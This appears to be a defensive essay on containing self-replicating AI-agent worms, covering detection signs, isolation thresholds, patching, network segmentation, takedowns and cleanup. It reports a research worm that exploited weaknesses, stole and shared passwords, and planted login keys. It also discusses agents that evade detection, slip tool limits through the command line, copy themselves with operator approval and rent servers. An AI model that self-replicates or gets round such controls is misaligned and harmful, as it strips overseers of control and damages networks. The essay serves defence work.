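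- *Failed attacks.* Only 44% of the Toronto worm's attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, and faulty code caused about two thirds of the failures. Many such failures leave error messages or crashed services behind.

The calls could also lead defenders to other infected machines. In the main Toronto experiment, each copy sent its calls to the machine that had infected it, which passed them up the chain. Anyone who recorded those calls could have reconstructed much of the infection tree.

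*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* lists three more signs that monitoring systems could look for. Infected machines reported back over unusual network ports, the worm added its own login keys to machines it had taken over, and it tried the same stolen passwords on many machines. The paper warns that these signs may not remain useful, because a future worm could use its reasoning to avoid detection as well as to attack.

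Some of the three signs will probably disappear faster than others. An attacker can easily change port numbers but would find it harder to stop reusing passwords, since at least four machines on the test network could be entered only with a login found elsewhere. Defenders can exploit this by planting decoy passwords that no employee uses. Any attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of an intruder, whatever attack came before it.

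An agent that controls a machine can switch off the machine's detection software as easily as its connection limits. For a similar reason, the Toronto researchers checked every machine from outside instead of relying on the worm's own logs. Cloud providers can similarly measure processor load and traffic from beneath the customer's operating system.

Outside experts have been fairly optimistic about detection. Several told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University said that even basic monitoring could flag some of the Toronto worm's scanning, repeated attack attempts and efforts to gain administrator rights.

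The argument about file size is strongest for the largest models. A 27B model compressed to 13.5 gigabytes is about as large as four or five hours of high-definition video, and the 8B model that spread in Anthropic's experiment could be smaller still. Copies of the Toronto worm on weak machines moved no weights. But using a small model doesn't remove every obstacle for a worm. The Toronto worm's model needed a graphics processor with about 80 gigabytes of memory, which few normal computers have, although Live Science describes the model as able to run on such machines. Agents that rely on smaller models also tend to make more mistakes, which leaves more failed attacks for defenders to find.

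No one knows how well these signs would work in practice, because the replication experiments had no defenders trying to detect the agent. The Toronto researchers' worm took five days to reach half the network, and they expect that time to shrink as models and hardware get faster. Researchers could get the two numbers most needed for the formulas above by testing how long common monitoring tools take to notice such a worm and how often they raise false alarms on the same network without it.

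### The cost of isolating the wrong machine

Infected machines are rare, so most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is infected, and the detector catches 99% of infected machines and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. For every 10,000 machines, it will flag about 100 healthy ones along with the infected one, so a flagged machine has only about a 1% chance of being infected. If a second, independent, equally accurate test also flags it, the chance rises to about 50%.

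Whether 1% is enough depends on what the machine does. Let H be the harm from leaving an infected machine connected and C the cost of isolating a healthy one. Isolation is worthwhile when the chance of infection is greater than

C/(C + H)

If leaving an infected office PC connected does 200 times as much harm as wrongly isolating a healthy one, the threshold is 0.5%, and a single alarm justifies isolation. For a hospital server that delivers test results to an emergency department, a mistaken isolation might do half as much harm as a missed infection, which raises the threshold to 33%, so the hospital should wait for the second test. These ratios are invented, but they show why using one automatic rule for every machine would be a mistake.

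Hospitals can't exempt themselves from automatic isolation, because infections harm patients too. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017. A better compromise is to block only what the agent needs to spread. A suspected server could keep its existing connections to patient monitors and medical records but lose the ability to open new ones. Hospitals would have to decide in advance which connections are essential, since that is hard to work out during an outbreak.

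Cloud customers who rent graphics processors move huge files, run models around the clock and answer requests from many other machines, so their normal work looks much like an AI worm's activity. Isolating one server can also cut off thousands of people who use the customer's service. The use of a decoy password or records of attacks on other customers would be better grounds for isolation than load or traffic volume.

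Attackers can also exploit automatic isolation by making healthy machines look infected, so that the defender's own system shuts them down. Limiting how many critical machines the system may isolate without human approval would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the response to a real outbreak.

For home computers, the internet provider may be the only organisation able to act. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers cut off infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Some private networks already did something similar, admitting a computer only if its security patches were up to date and its antivirus software found nothing, and sometimes moving the rest to a restricted network. Such a check would stop many ordinary worms, but a fully patched computer that an AI agent had entered with a stolen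 password could pass it.

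## Patching, varied software and divided networks

Isolation begins only after a machine is infected. Patching, varied software and divided networks act earlier, by reducing how many machines an agent can take over or how many it can reach from any one of them.

### How many machines have to be immune

Patching works like vaccination. If a share v of machines is immune, R falls to (1 − v)R, as it does with perfect throttles, so the outbreak shrinks only if v is above 1 − 1/R. At R = 5, more than 80% of machines must be immune. The rest remain vulnerable, but an infection among them soon dies out because most attacks land on patched machines.

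R rises with the time that machines stay infected, so quick removal lowers the share that defenders have to patch. The earlier estimates for AI agents give these shares:

| Agent | Infected machines last ten days | Infected machines last one day |
|---|---|---|
| 54-minute hops, 33% success | 99% | 89% |
| 54-minute hops, 6% success | 94% | 38% |
| Toronto worm's average rate | 75% | none |

Owners rarely patch such large shares of machines quickly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, cites data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months. When Microsoft patched serious flaws in its Exchange mail server in 2021, owners updated 80% of servers within 10 days and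 over 92% within 23 days. Attackers were already exploiting those flaws, which probably made owners patch faster. By the formula, 80% coverage contains a worm with R up to 5, and 92% contains one with R up to about 12.

An attacker can move much faster, because anyone can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. Halstead and Righetti report a test in which Claude Mythos wrote attack code for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. The first attack was ready 31 minutes after the patch came out. The Toronto worm used a far smaller model, but with published instructions it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with newly disclosed flaws. Many such flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Still, even the slowest agent in the table could multiply about 80-fold in ten days.

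### A worm with several ways in

The formula treats a patched machine as immune. That is true for a worm with one fixed attack, but an agent that can try many weaknesses may get into the same machine another way.

Take a network of 1,000 machines and five weaknesses, each present on 30% of machines independently of the others. A worm that can exploit only one of them has 300 possible victims. A worm that can exploit all five can infect any machine with at least one weakness, which is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83% of the network. Suppose that R for this second worm is 5, and that defenders then remove the weaknesses from every machine, one weakness at a time:

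| Weaknesses removed everywhere | Machines still susceptible | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 832 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 760 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 657 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 510 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 300 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the one weakness that the single-attack worm exploits would stop it, but the adaptive worm still spreads after defenders have removed four of the five weaknesses it can exploit. To stop the adaptive worm by reducing all five at once, defenders would have to cut the share of machines with each weakness from 30% to about 3.5%.

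Real weaknesses tend to occur together, because a neglected machine often has several. In the extreme case, the same 300 machines have all five weaknesses, so only 30% of the network is susceptible. Removing four of the weaknesses would still protect none of these machines, because the fifth would remain. The defender would do better to find those 300 machines and rebuild or disconnect them than to fix the weaknesses one by one.

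Installing every update on the day it appears fixes published software flaws, but not mistakes such as default passwords and badly configured services. The Toronto network contained both kinds of weakness. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the worm exploited them about equally well, with average success rates per machine of 52% for the published flaws and 55% for the mistakes.

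### Whether a large worm needs a rare exploit

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a large, destructive worm is the need for an "elite exploit", their term for attack code that needs no action from the victim, runs the attacker's commands remotely, gains at least administrator rights and works on more than 10 million systems.

Their main evidence is that only two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, have done major damage since 2009, and both appeared within 11 weeks of a public leak of advanced exploits from the US National Security Agency. The agency's analysts reportedly spent nearly a year developing the best-known exploit. By contrast, code that encrypts or wipes a victim's files, comparable to what those worms carried, sells for about $1,000.

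Two worms are limited evidence, and their history shows that turning exploits into a worm is hard too. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, but the people who turned them into hugely damaging worms worked for states. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this and estimate that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months to build. A lone attacker with a model that could write elite exploits but not build worms would still have to do much of that work.

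Researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to quantify the risk. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in mid-2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered around the end of that year. The questions described a scenario in which a freely downloadable AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months.

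| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with such AI | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over a world without it | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without it | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the forecasts of damage without such AI implausibly high, since large worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Their own model multiplies together the chance that someone can launch an attack, the chance that someone wants to, and the likely damage. They use it to estimate the extra harm from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

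The answers varied widely on some inputs. The researchers estimated a 4% chance that any experienced criminal group would be willing to launch such a worm in a given year, while the median estimate was 60% among experts and 90% among superforecasters. Only four experts answered that question, so their median depends on the middle two answers. The survey is better evidence that such AI would raise the risk than of how large the risk is.

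The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 or 2032 (the study gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. Both forecasts came before Mythos, which wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Claude Opus 4.6. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative, though they know of no Mythos exploit that meets all four of their conditions.

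### A head start for defenders

Survey respondents also considered a plan to give defenders such a model first. Four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters would have it without restrictions for four months, and then anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group surveyed thought this would lower the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

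Defenders would have to find the flaws, write the patches and get owners to install them in that time. AI speeds up installation the least. If finding and fixing the flaws took two months, two months would remain for installation. That could be enough at the pace Halstead and Righetti think plausible today, but at the pace of 2008 to 2014, fewer than half of users would have installed the patches. Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to peak in the first weeks and months after a model's release. Defenders may gain the advantage later, once companies can use AI to remove flaws from software before they sell it.

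### Common weaknesses in a crowded network

The Toronto worm spread mainly through ordinary weaknesses, which seems to contradict the idea that elite exploits are the bottleneck. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* notes that most real attacks also rely on known flaws, unpatched systems and bad configurations rather than newly discovered flaws.

Both studies can be right, because they describe different networks. Suppose a copy can make ten serious attacks before someone removes it, and that 44% of attacks on a vulnerable machine succeed, the Toronto worm's rate per attempt. If a share s of the machines it attacks is vulnerable, then

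R = 10 × 0.44 × s

and the worm spreads only if s is above 23%. In the Toronto network, s was 100%. On the open internet, firewalls hide most machines and the remaining weaknesses are scattered, so s would be far lower. An elite exploit raises s by making millions of similar machines vulnerable to one attack, and because that attack is ready-made, each copy can also make many more attempts.

A worm would therefore need an elite exploit, or something close to one, to cross the internet quickly, but common weaknesses may be enough for it to spread through a badly maintained organisation it has already entered. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that change their own code after release, so their damage estimates don't cover a worm like Toronto's. They say such worms could become a serious threat before AI can write elite exploits.

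### How hubs lower the threshold

These calculations assume that every machine can reach every other. In a real network, each machine links to only some of the others, and the pattern of links helps determine whether an infection spreads.

Let β be the rate at which an infected machine infects a neighbour along one link, and g the removal rate. If every machine has about k links, an infection persists only if β/g is above roughly 1/k. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) studied networks in which most machines have few links and a few hubs have a great many. It found that in a large enough network of this kind the threshold falls to zero, so even a very weak infection can persist. Hubs are easily infected because they have so many neighbours, and they then infect many others.

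A weak infection stays rare, however. In their model network, machines had six links on average, and the infected share settled at about

2e^(−g/(3β))

When β/g = 0.1, about 7% of machines stay infected, and when β/g = 0.05, about 0.25% do. If every machine had exactly six links, both infections would die out.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared the model with records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software that could remove them was usually on sale within days or weeks. If many people haven't installed the software, a virus still has plenty of machines to infect.

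Later work qualified this result. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) notes that any network of finite size has a threshold above zero. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that the tight local clusters in the real internet's connections also protect against spread. Defenders with limited time should still start with the hubs, the machines that connect to the most others. A survey of the field, *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), cites a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection.

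### A threshold for any network

A more general condition works for any pattern of links. Let x be a machine's chance of being infected while infections are still rare. That chance grows at β times the sum of its neighbours' chances and shrinks at g times its own. The infection soon settles into a pattern in which each machine's neighbours add up to the same multiple, Λ, of the machine's own chance. Mathematicians call Λ the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. The infection then grows at the rate βΛ − g, so it dies out if

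βΛ/g < 1

Wang and colleagues proposed this threshold in 2003, and Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved in 2005 that infections below it die out quickly.

If every machine has k links, Λ is k. One hub linked to 100 machines that have no other links gives Λ = 10, even though the machines average about two links each.

A tiny office network shows what division does. It has six machines in two offices of three, and β/g is 0.3.

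| Network | Λ | βΛ/g |
|---|---|---|
| All six machines linked to one another | 5 | 1.5 |
| Two separate offices | 2 | 0.6 |
| Two offices with one link between them | 2.41 | 0.72 |
| Two offices and an administration server linked to all six | 3.65 | 1.09 |

For the last row, let x be the value for each office machine and y the value for the server. Each office machine has two neighbours in its office plus the server, so Λx = 2x + y. The server has six neighbours, so Λy = 6x. Combining these gives Λ² − 2Λ − 6 = 0, so Λ ≈ 3.65.

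Dividing the network makes the infection shrink instead of grow, and a single link between the offices does little to change that. The administration server brings the infection back above the threshold for growth. Any outbreak among only six machines would soon end by chance, but the comparison also applies to large networks built the same way.

A shared password can do even more damage than the server. If the offices are separate only because their machines require different logins, one password that works everywhere links all six machines again and returns βΛ/g to 1.5. The Toronto worm's copies pooled the passwords they found, so a password left on one machine was soon available to every copy. NotPetya also used passwords taken from the memory of infected machines to reach patched ones.

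### Dividing a network against a slow agent

The eigenvalue condition assumes that an infected machine attacks along all its links at once. An AI agent that attacks one target at a time does not slow down when its list of targets shrinks from 1,000 to 50, until it has taken all 50. Against such an agent, dividing the network helps mainly by limiting how far each break-in can go.

In a divided network, we can count infected segments instead of infected machines. Suppose a segment holds n machines and the agent takes them all. If each infected machine causes an average of x infections in other segments before someone removes it, the segment causes nx new infected segments. The outbreak ends if x is below 1/n, which is 0.02 for segments of 50 machines and 0.1 for segments of 10. Smaller segments can therefore tolerate leakier boundaries. The calculation fails if an administrator's account works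 in every segment, because an agent that steals it can enter them all.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends dividing networks into very small segments and describes its own undivided test network as a worst case. It also recommends "zero trust" systems, which check every access request, even from inside the organisation. A stolen password is less useful if the system also checks which device sent the request and whether that user normally needs the service.

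Dividing a network can also cut an agent off from its model. Only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network counted as having a graphics processor, and copies on the others had to query a model elsewhere. An organisation could put its graphics-processor servers in a separate segment and allow only listed devices to use them. An infected printer left off the list could not reach a model inside the organisation, and blocking its internet connections would stop it from reaching one outside.

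All this takes work to maintain. Each boundary interrupts something people rely on, so staff ask for exceptions, and every exception adds a link. Someone has to review the exceptions and remove those nobody still needs.

### Connections that come and go

A network diagram shows the links that existed when someone drew it. Those links change as laptops move between offices and suppliers log in for maintenance, and an administrator may open a firewall for an afternoon. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) measures how much such a diagram can miss.

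The smallest example has four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and a defender who wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps, the only links are 0–1 and 2–3. At odd steps, they are 0–2 and 1–3. A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link between the halves and blocks nothing. A worm on machine 0 moves to machine 1 at an even step and to machine 3 at the next step.

In a larger version, 16,384 machines have a permanent ring of links plus others that rotate through 14 patterns. At a typical moment, the defender sees 2 links between the two halves of the network, but would have to block 8,194 to separate them permanently. Only one of the 14 patterns adds links between the halves, so a defender who watches for seven steps has a 50% chance of seeing it.

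Real networks seem much less extreme. Takashita also examined two years of maps of the connections between the internet's separately run networks. Over those two years, a region had only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many different outside links as it had on a typical single map. The huge gap arises in systems that rotate their links by design, as some data-centre networks do. Takashita did not measure office networks, where connections may change faster than on the internet as a whole.

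The paper recommends controlling every path that could exist, not only those that monitoring has recorded. Takashita tested this on a trading program by planting eight forbidden routes in its code. A search for forbidden names found two of them, while a check of every possible path through the program found all eight. A list of possible paths can also be incomplete, since on a second program the same checker at first reported only 3 of the 11 risky entry points because it didn't recognise some types of call.

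The same problem affects limits on an AI agent's tools. In one coding agent's toolset, Takashita identified ten kinds of action, such as writing files or reaching the network. Five of the ten remained possible through the command line even when the tools named for them were removed. The agent itself classified the tools, so this is a rough count.

Takashita also considers an agent that can ask an operator for permission to start copies of itself. If each copy makes b requests and the operator approves each with probability p, the population is certain to die out only if bp is at most 1. To guarantee this with eight requests per copy, the operator can approve no more than one in eight on average, even if every request looks sensible. A cap on the total number of copies works at any approval rate and is easier to enforce than a limit on the average. Takashita worked alone and built most of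 the systems tested, so others need to check the results.

### Varied software and its costs

If an organisation divides its machines equally among m kinds of software and a worm can attack only one kind, the worm's R is divided by m. A worm with R = 5 would stop growing in a network with five kinds of software.

The Toronto network already ran five families of Linux and three versions of Windows Server, and the worm still spread to most of it. Variety did affect how well the attacks worked. The worm's attempts to gain administrator rights succeeded 72% of the time on Linux but less than half the time on Windows. Its model seems to have been worse at controlling Windows from a command line, but better models probably won't have this weakness.

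Varied software also has a drawback, even against conventional worms, because each product has its own flaws. Suppose each product has a serious unpatched flaw 5% of the time, independently of the others, and a worm can exploit any such flaw.

| | One product | Five products |
|---|---|---|
| Time when at least some machines are vulnerable | 5% | 23% |
| Time when a worm with R = 5 can grow | 5% | 2% |
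| Time when a worm with R = 16 can grow | 5% | 23% |

With five products, one flaw exposes a fifth of the machines. That reduces the weaker worm's R from 5 to 1, so it can grow only when two products have flaws at the same time. The stronger worm's R falls from 16 to 3.2, so it can still grow through a flaw in any one product. This gives it more opportunities than before, although each outbreak usually reaches no more than a fifth of the network. A thief who needs to enter just one machine also gets more opportunities. The organisation has to pay people to maintain and patch five products instead of one, so it may patch all of them more slowly.

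Products that look different may also share a component, and a flaw in that component affects them all. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* suggests installing as few software components as possible on each machine. This complements modest variety between machines because it reduces the number of ways into each one. Variety seems most worthwhile for the few systems, such as backups and administration servers, whose compromise could undo the other defences. They should differ enough from office PCs that an attack that works on every PC does not also work on them.

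### Faster patching and ordinary good practice

Owners often delay a patch because it might break something they depend on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* therefore proposes that organisations use AI to attack their own systems, confirm which weaknesses are real, and test whether each patch works and is safe to install. They could also forecast how long a patch will take and compare that with how soon a worm might arrive. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half its network, which would leave time for an emergency patch only if an organisation could finish its tests within a day or two.

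Automatic patching needs a system that can change the software on every machine, and an agent that took control of that system could do the same. In the six-machine example, that system would be the administration server. Patching is safer if machines fetch updates themselves and accept only those with a valid digital signature, and if the signing key is kept somewhere the update server can't reach. Even then, an attacker inside the organization that makes the software could send out a harmful update with a valid signature.

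Installing updates, changing default passwords and correcting bad configurations would have closed many of the Toronto worm's ways in. But a worm can survive on machines whose owners don't take these routine steps. If 90% of machines were fully protected, an agent with R above 10 could still spread among the rest.

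## Shutting down an outbreak and cleaning up afterwards

Once a worm is established, defenders can take away something that every copy depends on, or they can clean the infected machines one by one. In past outbreaks, the first approach sometimes worked within hours, while the second often took years. Seizing control servers, the usual target, wouldn't disable an AI agent that carries its own model, because it needs no instructions from outside. But the agent would still depend on some things that other people control.

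### WannaCry and the unregistered address

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, began spreading at about 8:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. That afternoon the security researcher Marcus Hutchins ran a copy on a test machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it. His own account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), describes this as routine, since he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to count infected machines and look for ways to interfere with malware.

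Hutchins didn't yet know that WannaCry tried this address before doing anything else. The worm quit if it got an answer, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and attacked other machines. A colleague at first thought that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Hutchins checked by running the worm with the address reachable and then blocked, and it encrypted his files only when the address was blocked. Halstead and Righetti say this accident halted the attack after seven hours.

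Hutchins thinks WannaCry's address check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test systems answer every address lookup, even for addresses that don't exist, so malware can look up a nonexistent one and quit if it gets an answer. WannaCry always used the same address, so registering it made every copy that could reach it quit. Necurs, another malicious program, looks up five random addresses, so it is much harder to stop this way.

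In the epidemic equations, registering the address lowered the chance that an attack produced a working copy but didn't change the removal rate. The vulnerable machines stayed vulnerable, and attackers could delete the check. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that used a different address. The company registered that address too. Hutchins writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that WannaCry is still spreading, though without the ransomware. The surviving copies presumably lack the check or can't reach the address.

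NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, had no such address. It entered many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread inside their networks using leaked exploits and stolen passwords. Blocking the update would have protected only companies that the worm had not yet entered. According to Halstead and Righetti, NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. It still did severe harm around the world, roughly ten times WannaCry's by their estimate.

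### Cutting Conficker off from its controllers

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) explains that infected machines used a formula to generate 250 web addresses each day and tried to contact them for orders. Defenders had to register or block all 250, because the attackers could send orders by registering just one.

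Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to do this, and they mostly succeeded. But they made small errors twice in March, which let the attackers install a new version on some of the machines. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day, and if defenders missed one, the attackers could regain control. It could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

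The worm kept spreading even without controllers. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the coalition began taking over the addresses. The takeover still removed much of the danger, because infected machines could do little harm without commands. Defenders couldn't count on this with an AI agent, since each copy would already have its goal and could plan its own next step.

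### How slowly owners clean their machines

Conficker gives an unusually clear view of cleanup because its creators had abandoned it. The Conficker Working Group pointed the domain names the worm contacted at its own servers, which recorded the infected machines that connected. Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of these records to estimate how quickly infections declined in 62 countries. They counted IP addresses by the hour because many home connections change address daily, so a weekly count would include the same machine several times.

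After the peak, Conficker infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. In the median country they fell 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, so the number of infected machines halved about every 18 months. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people with infected computers seem to have replaced them later than other people did.

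Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected machines and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres sped up the cleanup of Conficker. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others soon caught the worm again. Automatic updates and cleanup tools that need no action from the owner looked more promising.

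Cleanup may be faster in an emergency than these rates suggest. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody controlled it any longer. Reinfections also slowed the measured decline, so owners probably cleaned machines somewhat faster than it suggests. Owners of expensive graphics-processor servers are more likely to notice an intruder than owners of old home PCs. The Conficker rates may be quite realistic for television boxes and similar devices.

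An AI agent would require far faster removal. The Toronto worm doubled every 38 hours on average with nobody removing it, so its infection rate was

b = ln 2/38 ≈ 0.018 per hour

Defenders must remove at least 1.8% of infected machines per hour, or about 35% per day, just to keep the outbreak from growing. This is roughly 340 times the median removal rate for Conficker. Removing machines at twice the hourly rate would halve the outbreak every 38 hours and reduce 1,000 infected machines to about one in 16 days.

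A single large takedown is less useful than continuous removal. If defenders remove a share q of infected machines at once and then stop, the outbreak returns to its earlier size after log₂(1/(1 − q)) doublings.

| Agent | Removal per day needed to stop growth | Recovery after losing 90% | Recovery after losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54-minute hops, 33% success | 99.98% | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 54-minute hops, 6% success | 80% | 1.4 days | 2.8 days |
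| Toronto worm's average rate | 35% | 5 days | 10.5 days |

The recovery times assume that many vulnerable machines remain and that the agent's methods still work. Defenders can use that time to patch the machines, but if they only clean them, they will have to clean them again.

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other small devices, has survived a takedown. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023, either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced the malware and ended its network activity. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. The surviving copies still spread through old flaws and weak passwords that many owners and manufacturers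 have never fixed.

### Shai-Hulud and stolen credentials

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 depended on a single public service to spread. That service was npm, from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages.

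GitHub, which runs npm, removed hundreds of infected packages so the worm could no longer reach new machines through them. Developers cancelled the stolen credentials, which stopped machines that were already infected from publishing more packages. Both measures reduced the infection rate and could work before anyone had cleaned the machines. But they did not prevent a second version from spreading through npm that November.

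MalwareTech describes security teams wiping the machine that raised an alarm without noticing that the intruder has already used a stolen password to move to another. If the password still works, the intruder can also return to the cleaned machine. Organisations often delay changing passwords because some service depends on them. Against an AI agent whose copies share passwords, as the Toronto worm's did, this delay could undo the rest of the cleanup, so defenders should cancel exposed credentials as they isolate machines.

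### What an AI replicator would still depend on

No single switch would stop every kind of AI agent, but most would need at least one thing that an outside organisation controls.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it | Which agents lose it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's closed model | the AI company | agents that call that model | open-weight copies |
| Cloud accounts | cloud providers | agents on rented servers | hijacked accounts and other providers |
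| Payment | banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | agents that rent servers | stolen machines cost nothing |
| Public download sites | Hugging Face and similar hosts | agents that download weights for each copy | direct copying between machines |
| Machines able to run the model | their owners and data-centre operators | every agent using that hardware | owners who don't notice |
| Internet connections | internet providers | agents on home and office machines | spread inside one network |

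Cloud providers are probably in the best position to shut down an outbreak. They can suspend an account, disconnect a server and preserve its disk for investigators without the customer's help. Because they can do this for many machines at once, their removal rate could be far higher than the rates for Conficker. But they would first have to identify which servers the agent is running on.

Removing a model from a public site would slow an agent's spread mainly among machines with slow upload speeds. Suppose home computers download at 100 megabits per second but upload at 20, and an agent copies a 54-gigabyte model with the hop times and 33% success rate used earlier. If each new machine has to get the weights from an infected one instead of a public site, the doubling time rises from about 4 hours to 14. Between data-centre servers with fast links both ways, the doubling time would barely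 change. Removal also takes the model away from legitimate users and can't erase copies that people have already downloaded. The site's download records may be more useful, since they could help investigators find infected machines.

The owners of graphics-processor servers control the scarcest resource that a self-replicating AI agent needs. They range from large cloud companies to university departments and individuals, so somebody has to contact them quickly. Internet providers can contact the owners of home machines because they know which customer is using an address. Most of the machines infected with Conficker were on these providers' networks. Providers can also disconnect customers who ignore warnings, though that could cut off an emergency phone or medical device in the same home.

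### Checking who rents computing power

"Know your customer" rules would make it harder for an agent to rent servers under false names. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

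The proposal was based on executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reporting requirement in particular. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

A rule like this would cover only some of the ways an agent could get servers. It targets foreign customers, so an agent using an American's identity might face few checks. The checks would also miss an agent that hijacks a verified customer's account and a worm that breaks into servers without signing up.

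Identity checks can still slow the growth of an agent that earns the money for its own servers, though, because they make each copy more expensive to start. In the earlier example, a copy needs $36 to start and makes a profit of 50 cents an hour, so the population doubles in about two days if copies pool their savings. If each copy also needs a false identity costing $100, an invented price, the doubling time rises to about eight days. The benefit shrinks if one identity can rent many servers, but a low limit on the number of servers a new account may rent would preserve the benefit.

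Verified identities can also speed up removal. If a provider discovers that one person or company is behind 50 accounts, it can suspend them all at once instead of finding each server separately. Providers would have to share these findings, or the agent could move to another provider.

### Worms that clean up after worms

Defenders could release a program that spreads the same way as the worm and repairs the machines it reaches. Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, did this against the Blaster worm. It entered through the same Windows flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine.

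The US Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm, but the software did not yet recognise Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia's traffic brought web services on 50,000 PCs to a near standstill. The Navy was about to install Microsoft's patch, which it had been testing for about a month because earlier patches had caused problems. A Navy official said he wished the patch had been installed two days earlier.

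Welchia's traffic was also preventing company administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, according to a Symantec executive quoted in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited reports that three quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network had become unusable, and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

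A counter-worm enters machines without their owners' permission. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access, even when it is well intended. A counter-worm also crosses borders, so permission from one government wouldn't be enough. Its developer can't test a repair on every kind of machine it will reach, and a restart that only annoys an office worker could interrupt a hospital system.

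A counter-worm also starts late. Let I be the number of machines infected by the original worm, C the number protected by the counter-worm and S the number that neither has reached. If both spread at the same rate b among N machines, then

dI/dt = bIS/N and dC/dt = bCS/N

The ratio of machines held by the counter-worm (C) to infected machines (I) never changes. If defenders release one copy when 1,000 machines are infected, the counter-worm will have protected only about one machine in a thousand by the time no unclaimed machines are left. It can do better if it can also enter and clean infected machines, but growing from one copy still takes time. Starting from thousands of machines would help more, but a defender who already has access to those machines can patch them directly.

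Police have found a safer way to clean machines remotely when malware is centrally controlled. In January 2021, investigators from several countries took over the control servers of Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems, then used them to send an update that removed the malware. The update reached only infected machines and added no self-spreading traffic. However, this method depends on a control channel, which an AI agent might not have.

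### Defensive AI agents

Proposed defensive agents range from assistants that sort alarms to programs that would enter other people's machines and fight a hostile AI there. An agent that works only on its owner's network avoids most of the legal problems of counter-worms, but it can still isolate the wrong machine or apply a harmful repair.

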